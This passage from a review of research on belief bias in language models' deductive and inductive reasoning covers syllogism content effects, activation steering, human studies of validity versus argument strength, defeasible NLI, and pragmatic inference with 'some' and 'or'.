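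Some later results looked less human. In *Evaluating the Deductive Competence of Large Language Models*, Seals and Shalin (2023) gave small models a puzzle about which cards to turn over to check a rule. Over 70% of people solve it when the rule is a familiar social one, such as a minimum age for drinking beer, compared with 10–20% when the rule is about letters and numbers. The models also did better with social rules, but they solved only about 30% of those puzzles.

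### When the model already accepts the hypothesis

Belief bias can also affect natural language inference. A model might label a pair "entailment" because it has learned that the hypothesis is true, without using the premise. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (McKenna, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested this by replacing premises at random. One original pair had the premise "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" and the hypothesis "George Bush is a politician from Texas". The altered premise was only that Bush resided in Texas, so the hypothesis was still true but no longer followed.

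They tested LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B, and separately asked each model whether each hypothesis was true, false or unknown. A model was about twice as likely to label the altered pair "entailment" if it had called the hypothesis true (1.9 times for LLaMA, 2.2 for GPT-3.5 and 2.0 for PaLM). Nearly all of these labels were mistakes, although the researchers' own check found that about 10% of the random premises did entail the hypothesis by chance.

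McKenna and colleagues attribute the effect to memory of the training text. They did not search that text, and directly measured only a link with what the model itself labels true. But another of their experiments also supports the memory explanation. "India exports tons of rice" entails "India exports rice", and the entailment still holds if Helsinki replaces India and Granny Smith apples replace the rice. GPT-3.5 recognised 92.3% of the entailments in the original pairs but only 55.3% after the researchers swapped in other well-known names. Some of its correct answers must therefore have depended on the names, which don't affect whether the hypothesis follows.

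This can make an ordinary NLI score misleading. On a scale where random guessing gets 0 and perfect performance gets 100, GPT-3.5 scored 85.0 on pairs where the right label was "entailment" if it had labeled the hypothesis true and "no entailment" if it hadn't. On pairs where the reverse was true, it scored 10.8. Telling the models to ignore memorized information made little difference.

### Are a base model's answers judgements at all?

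Chinchilla, LLaMA and PaLM were base models, trained only to predict text. Most models that people now use are instruction-tuned, which means that their developers trained them further on examples of instructions carried out well, and usually on people's preferences between answers. *Position* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2025) argues that researchers should not treat a base model's output as an attempt at a correct answer, and so should not treat its mistakes as a bias in its reasoning.

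They compare this to testing a tumour classifier on whether it can tell a patient's sex from a scan. If it did worse with older patients, that wouldn't show that such classifiers are biased at recognising sex, because it wasn't trained to do that. A base model is trained to produce likely text, which includes mistakes. A good textbook may print a wrong answer to explain the mistake, so a base model that continues a question with a wrong answer may be predicting the textbook correctly.

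Chan and colleagues also show that a model can produce a valid conclusion by simple copying. Given the text "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore", a model could find the name that has appeared only once, Sam, and repeat the words that followed it. The result, "Sam made dinner", is a valid conclusion. If the second sentence is instead "Sam made dinner", the same method produces "Ann had lunch", which doesn't follow, since Sam might have made dinner even if Ann didn't have lunch. The researchers gave 13 base models 7,600 prompts of each kind, and most of the models completed most prompts of both kinds in this way.

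These prompts only had the model predict the next words. They show that a base model can produce a valid conclusion without checking validity, but they don't show that it answers "valid or invalid?" by copying. Even if the objection is right, Chinchilla's answers still depended on believability. The objection undermines only the explanation that the model tried to judge validity and its beliefs biased the result.

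This objection is much weaker for instruction-tuned models. Chan and colleagues accept that correctness is a fair standard for these models, because developers train them to answer correctly, and warn only against assuming that a base model's errors will remain after instruction tuning. GPT-3.5 was instruction-tuned and had the highest of McKenna and colleagues' three ratios, so in that case the tuning had not removed the bias. The experiments in the rest of this section all use instruction-tuned models.

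### Separating belief bias from a habit of accepting or rejecting

In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026) tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms, made up of 40 original arguments and three variants of each. The variants used invented words, swapped the premises, or did both. They then compared each model's accuracy when belief and logic agree (a valid argument with a believable conclusion, or an invalid one with an unbelievable conclusion) with its accuracy when they conflict.

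On average, the models were 10.8 percentage points more accurate when the believability of a conclusion matched the validity of the argument. The gap was under 2 points for four models (GLM-4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS-20B), all of which judged at least 99% of the arguments correctly overall. Llama 3.2 3B, one of the weakest models, had the largest gap, at 46.9 points.

The small gaps are convincing, because a model that gets nearly everything right can't show much bias. The large ones are harder to interpret. Poddar and colleagues counted every conclusion with invented words as unbelievable, which left different proportions of valid arguments in the group where belief and logic agree and the group where they conflict. Their totals imply that the first group must contain 18 valid arguments and 64 invalid ones, while the second must contain 58 valid and 20 invalid. A model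 that rejected every argument without reading it would get 78% of the first group right and 26% of the second, so it would seem to have a belief bias of 52 points.

Llama 3.2 3B accepted only 16% of the valid arguments. The published accuracies imply that it accepted roughly a fifth to a quarter of the valid arguments with believable conclusions and about a seventh of the other valid ones. Belief may have had some effect, but far less than the 46.9-point figure suggests.

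Gemma 3 27B made the opposite error. It accepted 93.1% of the valid arguments (its recall), but only 61.0% of the arguments it accepted were valid (its precision), so it must have accepted more than half of the invalid ones. Its measured bias was −13.7 points, meaning that it scored higher when logic contradicted belief. A model that accepts too much will get that result because most of the arguments in which logic and belief agree are invalid. A judge with this fault would be too easy to convince of any conclusion, not only those it already believes, so it needs a different remedy from a judge with belief bias.

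### A cleaner measure

*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) avoids this problem by comparing valid arguments only with valid ones and invalid arguments only with invalid ones. Its 1,280 syllogisms cover all 64 possible combinations of premises, and half have true conclusions while half have false ones. For example, "all labradors are canines, all labradors are dogs, so some dogs are canines" is valid and has a true conclusion. "All canines are cats, all canines are dogs, so some dogs are cats" has the same valid form but a false conclusion.

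If A is a model's accuracy on one kind of argument, and "true" and "false" describe the conclusion, their formula for the content effect is

content effect = ½ × [(A(valid, true) − A(valid, false)) + (A(invalid, false) − A(invalid, true))].

The score is 1 for a model that always follows belief and 0 for one that ignores it. A model that accepts all arguments or rejects them all also scores 0, because both differences are zero.

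Qwen2.5-32B is an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. (The 32B is its size, 32 billion parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts.) Answering directly, without a chain of thought, it was right on 100.0% of valid arguments with true conclusions but on only 60.9% of those with false conclusions. For invalid arguments, it was right on 98.0% with false conclusions and 67.5% with true ones. So its content effect was

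½ × [(1.000 − 0.609) + (0.980 − 0.675)] = ½ × (0.391 + 0.305) = 0.348.

Both arguments about canines are valid only if each group has at least one member. Logicians traditionally assumed this, as do Bertolazzi and colleagues. Many modern textbooks don't, and the prompts don't mention it. A model could reject the argument about cats because it doesn't make this assumption, but it would then have to reject the one about labradors too. Qwen2.5-32B instead accepted every valid argument with a true conclusion.

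All ten of the models they tested had a positive content effect when they answered directly, from 0.063 for Qwen3-32B to 0.418 for Qwen2.5-7B. Gemma 3 27B scored 0.182, so it does have a belief bias, which Poddar and colleagues' measure had hidden. Averaging the ten models' results gives these error rates:

| Argument | Mistake | Direct answer | With a chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, true conclusion | Rejecting it | 2% | 1% |
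| Valid, false conclusion | Rejecting it | 36% | 8% |
| Invalid, true conclusion | Accepting it | 20% | 8% |
| Invalid, false conclusion | Accepting it | 7% | 3% |

The models accepted 20% of invalid arguments with true conclusions but only 7% of those with false ones, so they did sometimes treat a true conclusion as proved. More often, though, they rejected a valid argument because its conclusion was false. This matters when a model has to follow an argument from an assumption it would label false, as in a proof by contradiction.

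### What happens inside the model

Bertolazzi and colleagues then looked for the source of the bias in the models' activations. As a model processes a text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Each activation is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Researchers have found that many concepts correspond to directions in this space. For instance, moving the point forward or backward along one direction changes whether the model treats a statement as true or false.

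To find a direction for validity, they took the activation at the last token before the model's answer. They averaged it over all the arguments that the model called valid, averaged it again over all those it called invalid, and subtracted:

v(validity) = μ(valid) − μ(invalid).

The researchers used the model's own answers here, not the correct ones, because they wanted to know what the model represents as valid. They found a direction for believability in the same way, by asking the model whether each of 1,056 separate statements was true or false.

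The two directions were similar. Their cosine similarity was between about 0.5 and 0.64 for the two main models, on a scale where 1 means the same direction, 0 means at right angles and −1 means opposite. As controls, the researchers also computed a direction for whether a request is harmless and one for whether one word names a broader category than another. These had similarities of between −0.17 and 0.13 to the validity direction, so the similarity between the first two doesn't arise just because both tasks have two possible answers.

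Next they tested whether the overlap affects the models' answers. Adding the believability direction to the activations while a model judged an argument could change its answer from "invalid" to "valid", and subtracting it could do the reverse. The validity direction could also change a model's answer about whether a statement was true. In nine of the ten models, there was at least one layer where a direction taken from one task changed more than three quarters of the answers in the other. In the tenth, Qwen3-4B, it changed about half.

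This is good evidence that the two judgements share some internal processing, but what they share is less clear. They might share a general signal of approval that leads to "valid" in one task and "true" in the other. The steering worked only in later layers, close to where the model produces its answer, which would fit that explanation. The controls don't rule this out, because calling a request harmless or a category broad doesn't endorse a claim.

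The researchers also fitted a regression across 57 combinations of model and prompt to see whether models with more similar directions have stronger content effects. An increase of 0.1 in similarity went with an increase of about 0.056 in the content effect (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.10). Answering directly instead of with a chain of thought went with an increase of 0.188, more than the whole range of similarity from 0.5 to 0.64 would account for. So similarity is associated with the bias but leaves much of it unexplained.

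Bertolazzi and colleagues suggest that models represent the two ideas so similarly because of the training data. Most valid arguments that people write also have true premises, and therefore true conclusions, so a model seldom sees a valid argument for something false. They call this a conjecture and did not test it. One test would be to train otherwise identical models on texts with different numbers of valid arguments from false premises.

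### How much a chain of thought helps

In the same experiments, a chain of thought lowered Qwen2.5-32B's content effect from 0.348 to 0.096 and raised its accuracy from 81.6% to 94.6%. Its remaining mistakes were mostly on invalid arguments with true conclusions, 13% of which it still accepted, while it accepted no invalid arguments with false conclusions. Across the ten models, the content effect with a chain of thought ranged from about zero to 0.147. Qwen3-32B was an exception in that its content effect barely changed, from 0.063 without a chain of thought to 0.064 with one.

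Other results are less encouraging. In *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026) scored models by multiplying their accuracy by one minus the gap in accuracy between arguments where belief and logic agree and arguments where they conflict. A perfectly accurate model would score 100. A chain of thought raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 50.8 to 81.7 and Gemma 2 9B's from 51.8 to 69.9, but Mistral-7B's only from 30.2 to 34.3. Poddar and colleagues found no overall gain from adding "think through step by step" to the prompt, but they also told the models to answer with exactly one word, which may have stopped some from writing any steps.

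These are mostly small models, and a weak model's written steps can contain the same mistake as its direct answer. For example, the model may write that a premise is false, which has no bearing on validity. The safest conclusion is that a chain of thought usually reduces belief bias but doesn't reliably remove it.

Bertolazzi and colleagues found no significant difference in how similar the directions for validity and believability were with and without a chain of thought, although the bias was much smaller with one. This answers one worry about their method. A biased model calls more arguments valid when their conclusions are true, so its "valid" group contains extra true conclusions, which could make the two directions look alike. With a chain of thought, that imbalance nearly disappears, but the directions remain similar.

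It also means that similar directions don't have to produce biased answers. When Bertolazzi and colleagues plotted Qwen2.5-32B's activations, fewer arguments lay near the boundary between "valid" and "invalid" if the model had first written out its reasoning. Perhaps the written steps move most arguments far enough from the boundary that a small effect of believability no longer changes the answer. The researchers measured only the last token before the answer, so they can't tell whether the bias fades during the reasoning or is absent throughout.

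### Correcting the activations

If believability shifts a model's activations in the wrong direction, researchers can try to shift them back. Bertolazzi and colleagues averaged a model's activations over all the validity questions and subtracted the average over all the true-or-false questions. This gave them a correction vector that should represent what is specific to judging validity. They multiplied it by 1.5 and added it to the activations at one layer while the model judged arguments.

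For Qwen2.5-32B, this lowered the content effect from 0.348 to 0.072, slightly lower than with a chain of thought. But accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%, so the model made almost as many mistakes as before, though they depended much less on whether the conclusion was believable. The researchers also chose the layer and strength that worked best, which may make the result look better than it is. For Qwen3-14B, they report a much larger gain in accuracy, from 86.5% to 96.7%, but they also give 96.7% as that model's accuracy with a chain of thought, so the figure needs checking.

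Earlier that year, Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, had tried a different vector. They took a model's average activation when it judged arguments correctly, subtracted its average when it judged them wrongly, and added a multiple of the resulting vector to the model's activations. With the best multiple, Llama 3.2 1B's accuracy rose from 58.2% to 73.6%, and Gemma 2 9B became less biased but slightly less accurate. Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5-3B didn't improve when asked without examples. For these two models, multiples of one sign mainly improved accuracy on valid arguments and multiples of the other sign mainly improved it on invalid ones, so using the same multiple for every argument only traded one kind of error for another.

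Valentino and colleagues chose the sign separately for each argument. Their method compares the model's activation with stored activations from arguments already labelled valid or invalid, then steers the model towards the label that most of the closest matches have. Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy rose from 77.8% to 92.6%. This shows that the model's activations contain information about validity that it doesn't use in its answers. But the stored examples in effect decide the answer, and all the arguments come from a fixed list of forms, so the method may work by recognising familiar forms.

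Their measure of the content effect isn't comparable with Bertolazzi and colleagues'. It includes the difference in accuracy between valid and invalid arguments, so a model that calls too many arguments valid counts as biased even if the believability of the conclusions doesn't affect its answers.

Maraia and colleagues paired each argument with an abstract version that replaced some words with letters, such as "All X need Y" for "All flowers need water". They then trained small networks to predict the activation for the abstract version from the activation for the original. Steering towards the prediction raised the average score of six models from 58.1 to 97.0 in English. What the networks learned does not depend entirely on English wording, because they had seen only English but also raised the average from 47.8 to 85.6 in a group of languages including French and Chinese, and from 52.0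 to 68.4 in Bengali, Swahili and Telugu.

It is less certain whether any of this carries over to other kinds of argument. Valentino and colleagues tried their fixed vectors on ProntoQA, a test of deduction from many premises. Scores rose from 49.6% to 53.6% for Llama 3.2 1B and from 53.6% to 56.4% for Qwen2.5-7B, but fell from 62.2% to 52.2% for Gemma 2 9B. Some researchers instead add a formal check to the model, as in *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), an entry in a competition on this bias.

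### A true conclusion is not the same as a supported one

Bertolazzi and colleagues call a conclusion plausible if it is true in the real world, whatever the premises are. Their experiments therefore don't test whether models mistake strong support for proof.

One of Poddar and colleagues' examples is the argument that all flowers need water and roses need water, so roses are flowers. The conclusion is true, but the premises give almost no reason to believe it, since all living things need water. A model that calls this argument valid has probably relied on background information about roses. The argument is weak, so the model's mistake isn't overrating a strong one.

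The directions are uninformative here too, because the researchers computed one for truth and one for validity but none for how strongly premises support a conclusion. Computing that third direction would require arguments whose conclusions are all equally believable beforehand and whose premises range from weak evidence to proof.

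## Can models tell strong support from proof?

Psychologists test whether people can tell strong support from proof by giving two groups the same arguments. One group says whether each conclusion must be true if the premises are, and the other says whether the premises make it plausible. If people can tell the two apart, the groups should answer differently about arguments that are strong but invalid, like the one about "most patients with this rash".

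### One set of arguments, two questions

Lance Rips, a psychologist at Northwestern University, used this design in *Two Kinds of Reasoning* (2001) to compare two theories. According to one, people have separate ways of judging whether an argument is valid and whether it is strong. According to the other, they place every argument on a single scale of convincingness, and call it strong if it passes one threshold and valid if it passes a higher one.

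If there is only one scale, people judging validity and people judging strength should rank arguments in the same order. But Rips found arguments that the two groups ranked differently. Some were valid but odd, such as "Jill rolls in the mud and gets clean, so Jill rolls in the mud." Others were invalid but sensible, such as "Jill rolls in the mud, so Jill rolls in the mud and gets dirty." The group judging validity accepted more of the odd arguments, and the group judging strength accepted more of the sensible ones. Liew and Hayes (2013), in *Inductive and deductive reasoning in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder*, found a similar reversal among 100 students.

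Heit and Rotello (2005) pointed out in *Are There Two Kinds of Reasoning?* that a single scale might still explain this. People judging strength may add something they know, such as that mud makes people dirty, while people judging validity stick to the stated premises. The two groups would then be rating different arguments on the same scale.

To prevent this, Heit and Rotello replaced the actions with letters. "Jill does D and Jill does R, so Jill does D" is valid, and "Robert does not do V, so Robert does S" is not. Forty students judged whether the premises necessarily made each conclusion true, and another forty judged whether the premises made it plausible. A second experiment, with 96 people, used arguments about animals and fruit. It included valid arguments such as "all birds have property C, so all robins have property C" and invalid ones that generalized from robins to all birds.

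| Arguments | Accepted as valid | Accepted as strong |
|---|---|---|
| Letters, valid | 89% | 93% |
| Letters, invalid | 22% | 55% |
| Animals and fruit, valid | 92% | 88% |
| Animals and fruit, invalid | 24% | 57% |

People judging strength accepted more than twice as many invalid arguments, but a lower threshold alone may not explain this, because it should also let more valid arguments through. If how convincing an argument seems varies along a bell curve, with the same spread for valid and invalid arguments, then the answers about validity in the second experiment put the average valid argument about 2.1 standard deviations above the average invalid one. A threshold low enough to let through 57% of invalid arguments should then let through about 99% of valid ones, but people judging strength accepted only 88%.

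Heit and Rotello calculated this distance, which psychologists call d′, for each person. The average was 1.69 for people judging validity and 0.78 for people judging strength. The averages were similar for the letters, at 1.68 and 0.93. So people separated valid from invalid arguments better when they were asked about validity, which a change of threshold alone would not explain.

The people judging validity still accepted almost a quarter of the invalid arguments, so a model could make quite a few mistakes and do as well as these students. Students also called arguments like the one about Robert strong in 55% of their answers, which is odd because his not doing V is no reason at all to think that he does S. Many of them probably took "plausible" to mean "possible", in which case the experiment compared proof with something much weaker than strong support.

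### One scale or two?

Heit and Rotello thought it was too early to rule out a single scale, but their later work added evidence against it. *Memory, reasoning, and categorization* (Hayes, Heit and Rotello, 2014) describes a 2010 experiment in which people had to judge validity quickly. Under time pressure, their answers depended less on validity and more on the similarity between the things in the premises and the conclusion, making them more like the answers of people judging strength. Heit and Rotello proposed that people use two kinds of information, one about logical correctness and one about how well the argument fits what they associate with its subject, and that the question they are asked changes how much weight each gets.

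Lassiter and Goodman (2012), in *How many kinds of reasoning?*, argued that the difference comes from the meanings of "necessary" and "plausible". In their model, people have a single estimate *p* of how probable the conclusion is given the premises, and the word in the question determines how that estimate becomes an answer. Leaving out a small allowance for random answers, the formula is

chance of accepting the conclusion = *p*^α,

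where α is large for demanding words and small for lenient ones. If *p* is 0.5, an α of 3 gives a 12.5% chance of acceptance and an α of ⅓ gives 79%. If *p* is 1, the chance is 100% for every α. So a demanding word reduces the acceptance of uncertain conclusions but not of certain ones, and people seem to separate valid from invalid arguments better although they are using only one scale.

Lassiter and Goodman tested this by recruiting 507 people online and changing a single word in the conclusion, as in "it is plausible that horses have enzyme X". With "plausible", people accepted 94% of valid arguments and 82% of invalid ones. With "necessary", they accepted 82% of valid arguments and 41% of invalid ones. The formula does not explain the drop for valid arguments, because 1 to any power is still 1. Lassiter and Goodman suggest that people found some valid arguments less than perfectly strong.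 Some people may also have read "it is necessary that horses have enzyme X" as saying that horses need it.

The experiment also supports the suspicion about "plausible". The best-fitting α for a conclusion with "necessary" was 1.38 times the α for a conclusion with no such word. The ratio was 0.48 for "likely", 0.24 for "plausible" and 0.20 for "possible", so people were treating "plausible" almost like "possible".

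Rotello, Heit and Kelly (2019), in *Do modals identify better models?*, ran three large experiments with Lassiter and Goodman's words. A later version of the formula fitted the answers worst, and a model with two kinds of information fitted them best. But Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2018), in *Are there two processes in reasoning?*, had rejected every two-dimensional model they could test. The only model that fitted all three of their data sets had one scale and separate thresholds for the two questions. Brett Hayes co-wrote both this paper and the 2014 review.

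The calculation with the 99% assumed bell curves of equal spread. Without some such assumption, a single scale predicts only that both groups rank the arguments in the same order. Both groups did so in Heit and Rotello's second experiment, accepting valid arguments about typical animals and fruit most often, then valid arguments about unusual examples such as penguins, then invalid arguments about typical examples, and finally invalid arguments about unusual examples. Stephens, Matzke and Hayes (2019), in *Disappearing dissociations in experimental psychology*, checked the order of results in nine papers that supporters of two kinds of reasoning had cited, and found that much of the evidence for two kinds disappeared. Rips's reversal does break the order, but people's background knowledge might explain it.

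Nobody in this dispute denies that the question people are asked changes their answers, and a researcher can test a language model for the same behaviour without knowing how many scales it uses. The number of scales matters more for fixing mistakes. If a model rates valid arguments above merely strong ones but sets its threshold for proof too low, telling it to be stricter should help. If it rates both kinds about the same, a stricter threshold will make it reject valid arguments too.

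### A matching test for a language model

A test for models could use four arguments like these, about an invented disease:

| Argument | Must the conclusion be true? | Is it probably true? |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 patients on a ward have dax fever. Ben is one of them. So Ben has dax fever. | Yes | Yes |
| Exactly 99 of the 100 patients on a ward have dax fever. Ben and Cora are two of them. So at least one of the two has dax fever. | Yes | Yes |
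| Exactly 99 of the 100 patients on a ward have dax fever. Ben is one of them. So Ben has dax fever. | No | Yes |
| Exactly 2 of the 100 patients on a ward have dax fever. Ben is one of them. So Ben has dax fever. | No | No |

When 99 of the 100 patients have the fever, a model that mistakes strong support for proof would answer that Ben must have it, and a model that accepts only proof would reject even the claim that he probably does. The argument about Ben and Cora is valid because only one patient is well, so at least one of the two must have the fever. A model that has learned to treat "all" as a sign of proof and any other quantity as a sign of support would get this argument wrong.

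No argument is both valid and weak, because entailment is the highest degree of support. A valid argument can still look weak, as in one of Liew and Hayes's examples: if Jill rolls in the mud, she gets clean; Jill rolls in the mud; so she gets clean. Testing models with arguments like that would introduce the content effect, which arguments about an invented disease avoid.

The questions avoid the words "valid" and "plausible", which people often interpret loosely. A researcher should ask each question in a new conversation, so that one answer can't influence the other. Rips used separate groups of people for the same reason.

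The researcher could then vary the proportion of patients with the fever, from 60 in 100 to 999 in 1,000. As the proportion rose, a model that answers both questions correctly would become more confident that Ben has the fever but would never answer that he must have it. If a model did start giving that answer, the proportion at which it switched would show how much support it treats as proof. Each version would need to be paired with a valid argument, like the one about Ben and Cora, because a model could otherwise get a perfect score on the question about proof by always answering no.

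Four studies of language models, published between 2020 and 2025, each cover part of this test, but none includes both questions about the same arguments. The newest models tested are from 2024, so current models may do much better.

### Which argument is stronger?

*Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models* (Han, Ransom and colleagues, 2023) compared how people and two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, judge the strength of arguments. People who learn that cats have sesamoid bones, for example, are more willing to conclude that lions have them than that giraffes do. The researchers wrote 792 pairs of arguments like these, about mammals, birds and vehicles. People and models chose the stronger argument in each pair, and in a second experiment they rated arguments one at a time.

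The pairs covered eleven patterns that psychologists had found in people's judgements. GPT-3.5 missed many of them, but GPT-4 mostly agreed with people. GPT-4 clearly failed on only one pattern, in which an extra example weakens an argument. For example, people are less sure that bees have a property when told that flies and orangutans have it than when told only that flies do, because a property shared with orangutans no longer seems special to insects.

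All these arguments are invalid, so ranking them correctly does not show that a model can recognise a proof. Agreeing with people isn't always correct either. People often find "robins have property P, so birds do" stronger than "robins have property P, so ostriches do". This is a mistake, because if all birds have the property, ostriches do too, so the conclusion about ostriches must be at least as probable as the one about birds. Han and colleagues call this pattern a fallacy and doubt that it is a suitable target for AI models. They report that GPT-4 matched people here too, so its judgements of strength did not reflect the fact that the conclusion about birds entails the one about ostriches.

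### Does new information strengthen or weaken the conclusion?

Defeasible NLI, which Rudinger and colleagues introduced in 2020, instead tests whether a model can identify how an extra piece of information affects a conclusion drawn from some premises. Allaway and McKeown point out in *Evaluating Defeasible Reasoning in LLMs with DEFREASING* (2025) that many defeasible NLI datasets are about social situations and so also test common sense. Suppose the conclusion is that Rob is late for work because he missed the bus. Learning that he rides a bike to work weakens this more than learning that he rides a tricycle, but only because adults seldom ride tricycles.

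New information can't weaken a valid argument whose premises stay fixed. So a model that recognises that new information weakens an inference has enough information to work out that the inference was not a proof. But nobody asks it to, and it might still answer yes if asked whether the conclusion had to be true.

Allaway and McKeown's dataset, DEFREASING, has about 95,000 questions built on generics, which are generalisations without a word like "all" or "most". The generic "Cats sleep in trees" can be true even if some cats never do. In one example, the premises are that cats sleep in trees and that a Wumox is a cat, and the conclusion is that Wumoxes sleep in trees. The Wumox is invented, so the model has no other information about it. The model then gets one more piece of information and has to classify the conclusion as more likely, less likely or unaffected.

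Each percentage in this table is a model's accuracy on all questions of the same type as the example:

| Added information | Expected answer | Llama 3 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leopards are cats and sleep in trees. | More likely | 99.9% | 1.0% |
| Koalas are not cats but sleep in trees. | More likely | 93.6% | 0.0% |
| Cheetahs are cats but do not sleep in trees. | Less likely | 94.2% | 77.5% |
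| Dogs are not cats and do not sleep in trees. | No impact | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Cats sleep in beds. | No impact | 2.1% | 99.8% |

None of the 12 models did well on every type. Llama 3 had the best overall score, an F1 of 0.64, although it hardly ever recognised irrelevant information. Its accuracy was still 89%, because "no impact" is the right answer to at most about a tenth of the questions. This weakness lowers the F1 score more, because F1 gives the three answers equal weight. Allaway and McKeown tested GPT-4 on a smaller set, built from 200 generics, and it scored 0.42.

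GPT-4 almost never answered that the leopards made the conclusion more likely. Allaway and McKeown describe this as a strong bias towards answering "no impact". But GPT-4 may instead have treated "cats sleep in trees" as meaning that all cats do. The original argument would then be valid, and learning about leopards could not make it stronger. This reading would also explain why GPT-4 treated the koalas as irrelevant. The cheetahs would contradict the rule, which gives reason to doubt both the rule and the conclusion, and GPT-4 usually answered "less likely". If so, GPT-4 mistook support for proof because it treated a rule with exceptions as a strict one.

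These results can't show which explanation is correct, but a small change to the questions might. Some questions have an extra step: cats sleep in trees, leopards are cats, and a Wumox is a leopard. GPT-4 was right only 13% of the time when the added information was that leopards sleep in trees. A researcher could write "all cats" in one version and "most cats" in another. The information about leopards would make the conclusion more likely in the "most" version but add no support in the "all" version. A model that gave the same answer to both would be ignoring the difference between a strict rule and one with exceptions.

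The dataset already mixes rules that have no exceptions, such as "cheetahs are cats", with rules that do, such as "cats sleep in trees". If a model is told that a Wumox is a cheetah and that cheetahs do not sleep in trees, it should follow the statement about cheetahs rather than the one about cats, because more specific information takes priority. Seven of the 12 models answered more than 95% of these questions correctly. Some of that success may come from the word "not", since most of the models tended to answer "less likely" when the new information contained it. Datasets by Xiu and colleagues (2022) and Parmar and colleagues (2024) also use rules with exceptions. According to Allaway and McKeown, these datasets test which conclusions a model can draw from the rules, not how much new information changes the strength of an inference.

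Some of DEFREASING's labels are also debatable. People who answered 390 of the questions agreed with the labels 79% of the time. They often disagreed with the labels on questions about animals outside the group, like the koalas, and about exceptions that seemed like special cases, such as "moose that have lost their teeth", which the dataset treats as evidence against the idea that an unfamiliar kind of moose has teeth. On the remaining types of question, including the one with the leopards, people agreed with the labels 96% of the time. So most people think the leopards make the conclusion more likely, and GPT-4's answers differed from theirs.

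### Premises with "probably" and "allegedly"

Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty came closer to asking about proof in *Simple Linguistic Inferences of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2023). In one of their examples, the premise is that some people were "allegedly inhabiting the home", and the hypothesis is that they were inhabiting it. An allegation can be false, so the right label is neutral. The researchers wrote 100 such pairs and tried each with nine adverbs, including "supposedly", "possibly" and "probably". They asked each model whether the hypothesis was true, false or neutral, given the premise.

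The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored highest on these 900 pairs, at 70%. The other models, including the June version of GPT-4, scored between about 5% and 38%. On a sample from all the tests in the study, the majority answer of three people was right about 98% of the time.

All 900 pairs are neutral, so a model that accepts too many hypotheses will get a low score even if it has no special trouble with these adverbs. The June version of GPT-4 probably accepted too many. It was right on all 100 pairs in another test, where the correct answer was always entailment. For example, if a named princess has given birth, then someone has given birth. The March version got 84% on that test, so it can't have reached 70% on the adverbs just by answering "neutral" to everything. It must have been able to tell at least some hedged claims from plain ones.

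Basmov and colleagues also added openings such as "she realized that" and "I suspect" to premises from their other tests. "She realized that a balloon hit a light post" entails that something hit a light post, but "I suspect a balloon hit a light post" does not. ChatGPT, running a version of GPT-3.5, treated the two kinds of opening alike. Both made it choose entailment more often when it answered directly and less often when it wrote a chain of thought first, so the chain of thought didn't help it tell "realized" from "suspect".

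The adverbs differ in how much support they suggest. "Mike probably worked all night" gives good reason to think that he did, while "Mike possibly worked all night" gives much less. A model that labelled the hypothesis true after "probably" and neutral after "possibly" would be mistaking strong support for proof. A model that labelled it true after both might be ignoring the adverb. The scores of 70% and below combine all nine adverbs, so they don't distinguish between these two mistakes.

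## Do reasoning models make the opposite mistake?

A model can also err by being too literal. A colleague who says that some of the tests failed probably means that not all of them did, though the statement would still be literally true if they all had. Studies from 2026 suggest that many reasoning models interpret "some" literally. Some of these models also accept conclusions that are valid in textbook logic but that hardly anyone would draw.

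### Where everyday inference and classical logic differ

In *Are Natural Language Inference Models IMPPRESsive?*, Jeretič, Warstadt and colleagues (2020) explain that listeners infer "not all" from "some" because they expect a speaker to make the most informative true statement. The inference works only if the speaker knows the facts. A nurse who had visited only half the ward could say that some patients have measles without suggesting anything about the other half.

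Permission leads to a similar inference, called free choice. A child who hears "you may have cake or fruit" concludes "I may have cake". In the standard logic of permission, "you may do X" means that X happens in at least one situation where nobody breaks a rule. By that definition, "you may have cake or fruit" is true even if the rules allow only fruit, so it doesn't entail "you may have cake". Linguists disagree about whether inferences like this are pragmatic or part of what the words mean. In *Experimental Pragmatics with Machines*, Tsvilodub, Marty and Ramotowska (2024) found that, both in people and in the best models they tested, several inferences from "or" behave quite differently from the inference that takes "some" to mean "not all".

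People also reject some inferences that classical logic, the kind in most textbooks, counts as valid. In classical logic, "if" is the material conditional, so any "if" sentence with a false "if" clause is true. Since 2 + 2 is not 5, it follows that if 2 + 2 is 5, there is a blue car outside. Logicians call such a conditional vacuously true. Another example is Ross's paradox. In the standard logic of obligation, "you must tell the truth" entails "you must tell the truth or lie", because anyone who tells the truth does one of the two. To most people, the conclusion sounds like permission to lie.

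### What earlier models did

Jeretič and colleagues built a dataset called IMPPRES to test whether NLI models label sentence pairs by strict logic or by what people usually imply in conversation. They gave many of the pairs two acceptable labels. For example, if the premise contains "some" and the hypothesis contains "not all", the logical label is neutral and the pragmatic label is entailment.

They tested BERT, an early Google language model, after training it on MNLI. On the pairs with "some" and "all", its answers matched the pragmatic label 55% of the time, the logical label 36% of the time and neither 9% of the time. So BERT often, but not consistently, treated what a speaker suggests as something the words entail. It probably didn't learn this from MNLI. Three experts checked 200 MNLI pairs, and at least two of them agreed on only three examples of this general kind of inference, none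 of which involved "some" and "all". The pragmatic answers also weren't clearly wrong by MNLI's loose standard of entailment.

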